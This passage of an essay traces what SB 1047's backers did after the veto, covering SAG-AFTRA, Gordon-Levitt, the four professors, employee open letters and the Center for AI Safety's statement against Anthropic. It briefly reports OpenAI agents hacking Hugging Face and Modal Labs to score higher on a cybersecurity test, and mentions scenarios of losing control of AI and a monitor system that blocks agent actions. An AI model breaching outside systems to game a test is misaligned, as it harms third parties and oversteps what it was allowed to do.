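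In 2024 the union wrote to Newsom only after the legislature had passed SB 1047. These documents would miss a similarly late letter about SB 53, though there is no sign that the union sent one. Individual artists may have helped, since Economic Security Project (2025), whose California affiliate co-sponsored SB 53, counted "celebrities" among the bill's backers. The sponsors also needed famous people less than in 2024, because SB 53 drew on advice from Newsom's own working group.

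The union was much more active on preemption. In March 2023, SAG-AFTRA had co-founded the Human Artistry Campaign, an alliance of creative groups concerned with AI. The campaign's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter of 23 May, urged Senate leaders not to preempt state AI laws.

In December 2025, SAG-AFTRA and ten other unions welcomed Congress's decision to leave a ban on state AI laws out of the annual defence bill. In their statement, *Arts, Entertainment, and Media Unions Applaud Exclusion of AI Moratorium* (Department for Professional Employees, AFL-CIO, 2025), they warned that stopping states from enforcing "AI safety laws" before Congress acted would be "an invitation for lawlessness". When Trump issued his executive order against state AI laws the same week, NAVA (2025) opposed it as a threat to workers' livelihoods.

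Opposition to preemption helped SB 53, since most of these proposals would have overridden it along with the replica laws. But the December statement cited deepfakes, transparency and bias as examples of what state laws address, and it emphasized the harm to the unions' own members. It is therefore weak evidence that the alliance lasted.

SAG-AFTRA's interests and those of AI safety campaigners diverged in March 2026. On 20 March, the White House published a framework for national AI legislation that would override state rules. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA ‘Strongly Supports’ Trump’s AI Policy Framework, Says Members ‘Deserve Protection’* overstates the union's response. In the statement TheWrap quotes, SAG-AFTRA "welcomes" the framework as a whole but strongly supports only its call for a federal law against abusive replicas. The union does not mention the plan to override state rules.

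This is consistent with the December statement, in which the unions said they supported federal legislation but opposed blocking state laws while there was nothing to replace them. A federal replica law would make up for much of what performers stood to lose from preemption, but it would not replace SB 53. A union committed to frontier AI safety would have had reason to point this out, and SAG-AFTRA seems not to have done so.

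### Astin's presidency

SAG-AFTRA's members elected Astin president on 12 September 2025, 17 days before Newsom signed SB 53. Astin had been one of SB 1047's best-informed supporters in Hollywood, and SAG-AFTRA was the largest artists' organisation to have endorsed the bill. His official SAG-AFTRA biography, *Sean Astin* (2026), lists his master's degree in public administration and his testimony to Congress on replicas, but not his part in the SB 1047 campaign.

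As president, Astin has mostly spoken about likenesses and copyright. In October 2025 he and Crabtree-Ireland attacked Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, because copyright owners had to opt out if they did not want their work used. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s Sean Astin Condemns Sora 2’s ‘Opt-Out’ Copyright Model* quotes their warning that this "threatens the economic foundation of our entire industry". TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action ‘Against AI Abuse’* reports that a few days later he thanked Newsom for signing SB 683, which lets courts order the removal of an unauthorised replica while a case is still going on. The union's leaders showed no sign of resenting the veto.

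In early 2026 the union was also preparing for its first negotiations with the studios since the strike. Astin told the Associated Press that members had seen AI coming at least two years before the 2023 talks (*Sean Astin's takes on the threat of AI*, 2026).

The union's main goal in Congress was the NO FAKES Act, which would give everyone a federal right to control replicas of their voice and likeness. Joely Fisher and Jason George, who had both supported SB 1047, led the campaign. George, an actor in *Grey's Anatomy*, had called on Newsom to sign that bill. They co-chair the union's government affairs committee and explained the NO FAKES Act on a podcast from SAG-AFTRA (2026) in June. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the act unanimously on 18 June, according to the Motion Picture Association's *MPA Statement on Senate Judiciary Committee Advancing the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The association,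 which is the studios' trade group, also supports the act, so on this issue the union is on the same side as the employers it struck against in 2023.

Twelve days later Astin testified to a House subcommittee that deals with both intellectual property and AI. He said in *Testimony of Sean Astin* that his focus was "nonconsensual digital replicas". He also spoke for people other than actors, mentioning teenagers humiliated by fake images and arguing that every American should own their voice and likeness as property. He accused the technology's makers of releasing it recklessly. But he did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over AI, and he does not appear to have campaigned on them as president.

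SAG-AFTRA sponsored AB 412, a 2025 California bill that would make AI developers list the copyrighted works they trained on. It stalled in the state Senate that year. George testified for the union at a legislative hearing in December, and he told a reporter that he thought all voice artists would be in trouble within three to five years. *Hollywood’s AI copyright frustrations boil over* (Katzenberger, Mui and Ventura, 2025) also quotes Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, who expected courts to strike the bill down because federal copyright law limits what states can do.

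AB 412 gives performers a stake in xAI's lawsuit, because the bill would be hard to defend if xAI persuades the Ninth Circuit that California cannot make AI companies describe their training data.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The best evidence that SAG-AFTRA's interest in AI safety outlasted SB 1047 is that the union signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) as an organisation. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published the declaration on 4 March. The union's general counsel, Jeffrey Bennett, and several members of its Los Angeles board also signed in their own names.

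Some of the declaration's demands, such as an off switch for powerful systems and legal liability for developers, resemble those in SB 1047. Others are much tougher, including the ban on superintelligence, independent review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems that might be hard to control, and criminal penalties for executives whose prohibited systems target children or whose systems cause catastrophic harm. Performers would benefit from a few of the declaration's principles, including labels on AI content that people could mistake for human work. None of its principles mentions copyright, the subject the union was lobbying on hardest in California.

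SAG-AFTRA signed the declaration alongside other SB 1047 backers, including Encode, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Lawrence Lessig. This doesn't by itself show that the 2024 campaign had brought the union into the AI safety movement for good.

But SAG-AFTRA may have signed the declaration for reasons unrelated to SB 1047. The American Federation of Teachers and the AFL-CIO's technology institute signed it too, and many unions have their own reasons to oppose what its drafters call a "race to replace" people. Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, names supporters from the consumer advocate Ralph Nader to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. The Verge reports that church leaders, conservative academics and labour representatives attended the New Orleans meeting that produced the text. The coalition is so broad that past support for SB 1047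 explains little about who joined.

Signing the declaration also required no lobbyists and used up no goodwill with a governor. About three weeks later, the union welcomed Trump's framework without publicly mentioning the state safety laws that the framework would override. SAG-AFTRA seems willing to lend its name to AI safety, while it uses its money and political influence to protect its members' trade. That was already true in 2024, when it worked on the replica bills and SB 1047 at the same time, so it is misleading to say that it later "returned" to likeness and pay.

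### Gordon-Levitt, Ruffalo and the Creators Coalition

The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt has done more on AI safety since the veto than any other prominent signer of the artists' letter. He signed both the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence and the Pro-Human declaration. In December 2025 he told Fortune (2025) that AI companies should have to follow laws because their internal policies had failed. Among other examples, he cited AI companions that reportedly behaved inappropriately with children, which he said company ethicists had approved.

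When Gordon-Levitt made similar criticisms in a New York Times video, a Meta spokesman pointed out that Gordon-Levitt's wife had been on the board of OpenAI, Meta's rival. This was a poor answer because Gordon-Levitt wanted laws for the whole industry and had backed a bill that OpenAI opposed. But the connection suggests he may have known a good deal about the safety debate before SB 1047, in which case the bill probably wasn't what got him interested.

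Gordon-Levitt has campaigned on artists' rights at the same time. On 16 December 2025 he launched the Creators Coalition on AI, which he founded with the filmmakers Daniel Kwan and Jonathan Wang. The Decoder's *Oscar winners and Hollywood A-listers launch coalition to set AI rules* lists its four concerns as consent and pay for training data, jobs, safeguards against deepfakes and misuse, and keeping human creativity in the work. Catastrophic risk is not among them. PetaPixel's *Creators Coalition Will Face Down the Threat From Generative AI* (2026) quotes a video in which Gordon-Levitt said the threat to creators came from AI companies' "unethical business practices" and not from the technology itself.

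Ruffalo also supports the coalition, and that support is the clearest sign of his continued interest in AI policy. Frances Fisher, who was on SAG-AFTRA's negotiating committee when she signed the 2024 letter, instead signed the Pro-Human declaration. None of the three appears to have said publicly that SB 1047 led to their later work.

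## What did the AI lab employees and the professors do next?

Most of the best-known employees and professors who backed SB 1047 worked on AI safety before the bill and continued after the veto. They have often supported the same causes since, but some of them took opposing sides in a dispute over Anthropic in November 2026.

Several of the employees and professors had joined forces before they endorsed SB 1047. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI, and more than a dozen other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google signed a letter calling for stronger protection for AI whistleblowers (The Markup, 2024). Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, and Lawrence Lessig represented the group without charge. That month, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the letter at the start of its analysis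 of SB 1047.

### The professors' letter and the dispute with Fei-Fei Li

On 7 August 2024, three weeks before the Assembly vote, the four professors wrote to Newsom and the legislature's leaders. Bengio (Université de Montréal) and Hinton (University of Toronto) had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Russell (Berkeley) co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Lessig (Harvard) helped found the field of internet law.

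*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called SB 1047 the "bare minimum for effective regulation". Under the bill, developers would not need a licence, or permission to train or release a model. They would assess their own risks, and would not face strict liability, under which they would have to pay for the damage from a catastrophe even if they had been careful. The professors thought some catastrophic risks from AI might emerge within years, and complained that the systems that might cause them were regulated less than sandwich shops.

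Some investors had dismissed these dangers as science fiction. The professors replied that, if so, companies should not mind being accountable for preventing them. This is a weak argument, because a company has to pay for tests and audits whether or not the danger is real. Their better argument was that large developers had already promised to take many of the same precautions. A law would require the companies to keep those promises even when they were tempted to break them to compete.

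The professors had called the bill the "bare minimum", but they continued to support it after the legislature weakened it later that month. In early September, Lessig and other academics admitted that it did not address every risk but called it a "solid step forward", according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*.

Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who later helped lead Newsom's working group, made the best-known academic case against the bill in a column for Fortune that August. She argued that the bill would punish developers for what other people did with their models. She said developers would then share fewer models openly, which would hurt the universities and small companies that depend on them. TIME noted that Li's new startup had received money from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm campaigning against the bill.

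Bengio answered her on 15 August in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024), a column that Wiener's office helped to arrange. He pointed to the bill's $100 million threshold and the limit on its shutdown duty. He supported open-source software but did not think it was always good. He wrote that people were already using one open model to produce child sexual abuse images on a massive scale, and that its developer could not withdraw the model.

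Li mainly worried about people who build on large models without training their own, and the $100 million threshold did not address that. Bengio nearly conceded her point about open models. He accepted that compliance would be more than a "trivial box-checking exercise" for the makers of much more advanced open models, but thought the burden was justified. They disagreed mostly about how dangerous the next models would be, and neither could prove their view in 2024.

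### The employees' statement

Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former OpenAI employee, wrote their own letter to Newsom and the legislature's leaders on 22 August, after OpenAI came out against the bill. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024), they said they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely. They alleged that it had released GPT-4 in India, violating its own safety procedures, and had threatened departing staff with the loss of millions of dollars in shares unless they promised never to criticise it. In their view, OpenAI was opposing rules it already claimed to follow.

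They contrasted OpenAI's conduct with Anthropic's willingness to negotiate, though they disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic had requested.

A much larger group of current and former AI company employees published a statement on 9 September, while the bill awaited Newsom's decision. They warned that the most powerful models might soon help people obtain biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and said it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for these dangers and adopt reasonable safeguards. This helped the bill's supporters because it came from the people who would have to do the testing.

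Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113 signatures on the statement, and Axios reported "around 120". By the time of the veto, the bill's sponsors were claiming more than 120. More people probably signed after the statement came out.

Tech.co, relying on the San Francisco Standard, reports that only 37 of the 113 signers then worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. Those 37 took the greatest risk. The others included former employees, some anonymous signers and staff of Anthropic, which was not opposing the bill. The headline therefore overstates how many signers were defying their employers.

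The signers included Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic; Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI before he left for Anthropic; and Rob Keele, xAI's head of legal affairs. Kokotajlo, Saunders and Hinton also signed. Hinton qualified because he used to work at Google.

### The employees after the veto

Saunders testified to a Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024, while Newsom was still considering the bill, and asked for better whistleblower protection. In April 2025 he and Kokotajlo joined Lessig's brief against OpenAI's restructuring. Kokotajlo also founded the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts how AI will develop. It became widely known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and humans lose control of them. The group later registered support for SB 53.

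Olah and Leike stayed at Anthropic and continued their safety research. Keele left xAI in August 2025, a few months before the company sued California over the state's training-data law.

Kokotajlo, Saunders, Olah and Leike are not typical signers. They were all working on AI safety, or campaigning for it, before September 2024, so their later work is weak evidence about the bill's influence. The careers of less famous signers would be better evidence, but few of them have spoken publicly about what they did next.

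AI employees have kept writing joint letters across company lines. In early 2026 hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed "We Will Not Be Divided", which backed Anthropic in a dispute with the Pentagon. They urged their companies to refuse military use of their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. They were defending a competitor, which suggests that some of the solidarity of 2024 had survived or returned. But they were appealing to their employers and did not ask for a law.

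### "Pacing the Frontier"

The closest successor to the 2024 statement came out on 28 July 2026. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Its agents had hacked Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach made OpenAI pause its model training. Sam Altman then said that developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare.

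*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that their systems might then improve faster than people could understand or control them. It said that no company or country wanted to slow down alone, and that nobody yet had the tools to slow everyone down together. Its signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

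The number of signers rose quickly. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 on the first day. The letter's website later showed 1,171, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days after that.

Olah and Leike signed both this letter and the 2024 statement. The total overlap is probably larger, but it could not have included everyone, because only people then working at AI companies signed the 2026 letter. That excluded Kokotajlo, Saunders and Hinton, so their absence doesn't show whether they supported it.

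The new signers also took less of a risk. In 2024 the 15 OpenAI employees contradicted their company. In 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, signed the letter, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that both companies endorsed it. This backing gave the letter more political weight, but it makes a signature weaker evidence that someone was willing to take a personal risk for AI safety.

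The signers also asked for much less than SB 1047, which would have put enforceable duties on large developers. They wanted tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). *Pacing the Frontier* did not support any bill or ask any company to slow down.

The letter addressed the race between AI developers, which SB 1047 had mostly left alone. A company could have followed every rule in the bill and still raced its competitors to build the next model, and California could not have slowed developers in China.

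Signers disagreed about how urgent this was. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote beneath the letter that the world was in a "deadly race" and that developers had to coordinate to slow it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. The letter was vague enough for both to sign, which helps explain how it got ten times as many signatures as the 2024 statement.

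### The professors and SB 813

The four professors acted together again less than seven months after the veto. On 17 April 2025, they and 17 other academics and policy experts signed a letter supporting SB 813, a California bill from Senator Jerry McNerney. Fathom (2025), a nonprofit co-sponsor of the bill, published the letter.

Under SB 813, the Attorney General would have accredited private bodies called multi-stakeholder regulatory organisations. These bodies, run by independent experts, civil society groups and industry leaders, would have set safety standards and checked whether developers met them. Developers who chose to take part would have received some protection under state law. The signers argued that such bodies could revise their standards faster than a government agency as the technology changed.

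It was surprising that the four supported this bill, because McNerney's scheme was voluntary and in 2024 they had written that the public could not rely on companies' voluntary commitments. They might have answered that a company joining the scheme would have had to meet standards written by someone else, whereas SB 1047 let developers assess their own risks, although it also required outside audits.

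The legal protection is harder to defend. Someone harmed by a certified model might have found it harder to win damages, even if the certifying body had been careless. Developers could also have looked for the most lenient certifier, and certifiers might have relaxed their standards to attract business. The Attorney General could have limited this by refusing accreditation, but only if the office had enough expertise to recognise a weak standard.

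California State Senate's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes* reports that milder proposals were winning support from some people who had opposed SB 1047. That support was not enough to get SB 813 enacted in 2025, when the legislature passed SB 53.

The four professors seem to have been less prominent in the campaign for SB 53 than they were in 2024, though Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI registered its support. Hinton and Bengio also backed New York's RAISE Act. Supporting these bills would not have earned the professors money or protected their jobs, so it is better evidence of lasting commitment than a union's support for a law on digital replicas.

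They also worked outside the state legislatures. Hinton and Russell, who had supported Encode's brief against OpenAI's restructuring, signed an open letter in April 2025 asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the restructuring. Lessig's brief for the former OpenAI employees continued the work he had begun with the whistleblowers in 2024.

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would only estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Most companies want to build agents, which pursue goals and act on their own. Scientist AI could be used to check those agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm, and blocking the action if that chance was too high. Bengio had told TIME in 2024 that companies locked in a race for profit would not solve the most serious risks on their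 own, and LawZero is his attempt to solve some of them outside that race.

In October 2025, Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute that went much further than SB 1047, which would have let companies build any model they liked if they took reasonable care. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Russell argued that this was not a ban in the usual sense, since it only required developers to prove first that their technology was safe. But nobody knows how to prove that, so in practice it would be a ban of unknown length.

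### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement against the company. The Center had helped organise the SB 1047 campaign, and Anthropic was the only leading AI company that had sided with it.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* said Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It accused the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its own safety pledges and lobbying for rules that served its interests, and concluded that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company".

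*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the center's more detailed charges against Anthropic. The center said that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitments to pause unilaterally that had been in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it handles dangerous models. It also accused the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills and of telling investors that self-improving AI was one of its main advantages.

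Lessig and Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, were among the first signers. Emerson Spartz also signed; he co-founded Nonlinear, which had registered support for both SB 1047 and SB 53. Gretchen Krueger, one of the former OpenAI employees Lessig represented in 2025, signed too. Hinton, Bengio and Russell were not on the first day's list, and neither were Kokotajlo, Saunders, Olah or Leike. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, so some of these seven may have signed later.

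The signers shared a distrust of Anthropic but little else. They included Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, and Holly Elmore, who runs a group that wants to pause its development. It is therefore hard to tell from the statement which policies its signers support. Verdon and Lessig could agree that Anthropic was misleading people and still take opposite sides on a bill like SB 1047.

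Anthropic had already answered similar criticism in September, when one of its researchers resigned and accused it of "gambling with our lives". A spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities and the same Responsible Scaling Policy, which it said still set out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards.

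The researcher rejected Anthropic's strategy but explained the reasoning behind it. In a passage quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote that the staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first", and that they believed the world would be safer if Anthropic led because no competitor would be as responsible. On this view, a company that stops alone only gives the lead to a less responsible one. *Pacing the Frontier*, which Amodei signed, calls for tools that would slow everyone at once, for a similar reason.

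That argument can justify Anthropic's decision to keep building, but the company could also use it to excuse breaking almost any promise that its competitors have not made. A promise to pause mattered most when keeping it would let a competitor get ahead, so the center's complaint about the dropped commitments is its strongest.

The charge about lobbying is harder to judge. In October 2026 Anthropic's draft of a federal AI safety bill leaked to the press. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said that congressional offices had wanted to see its proposals written as legislation, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted passed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company that circulates a bill is telling legislators what it will settle for, and that these terms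 were far too weak.

Anthropic's record in California supports both sides. It pushed to weaken SB 1047, but then supported the amended bill while its main competitors opposed it.
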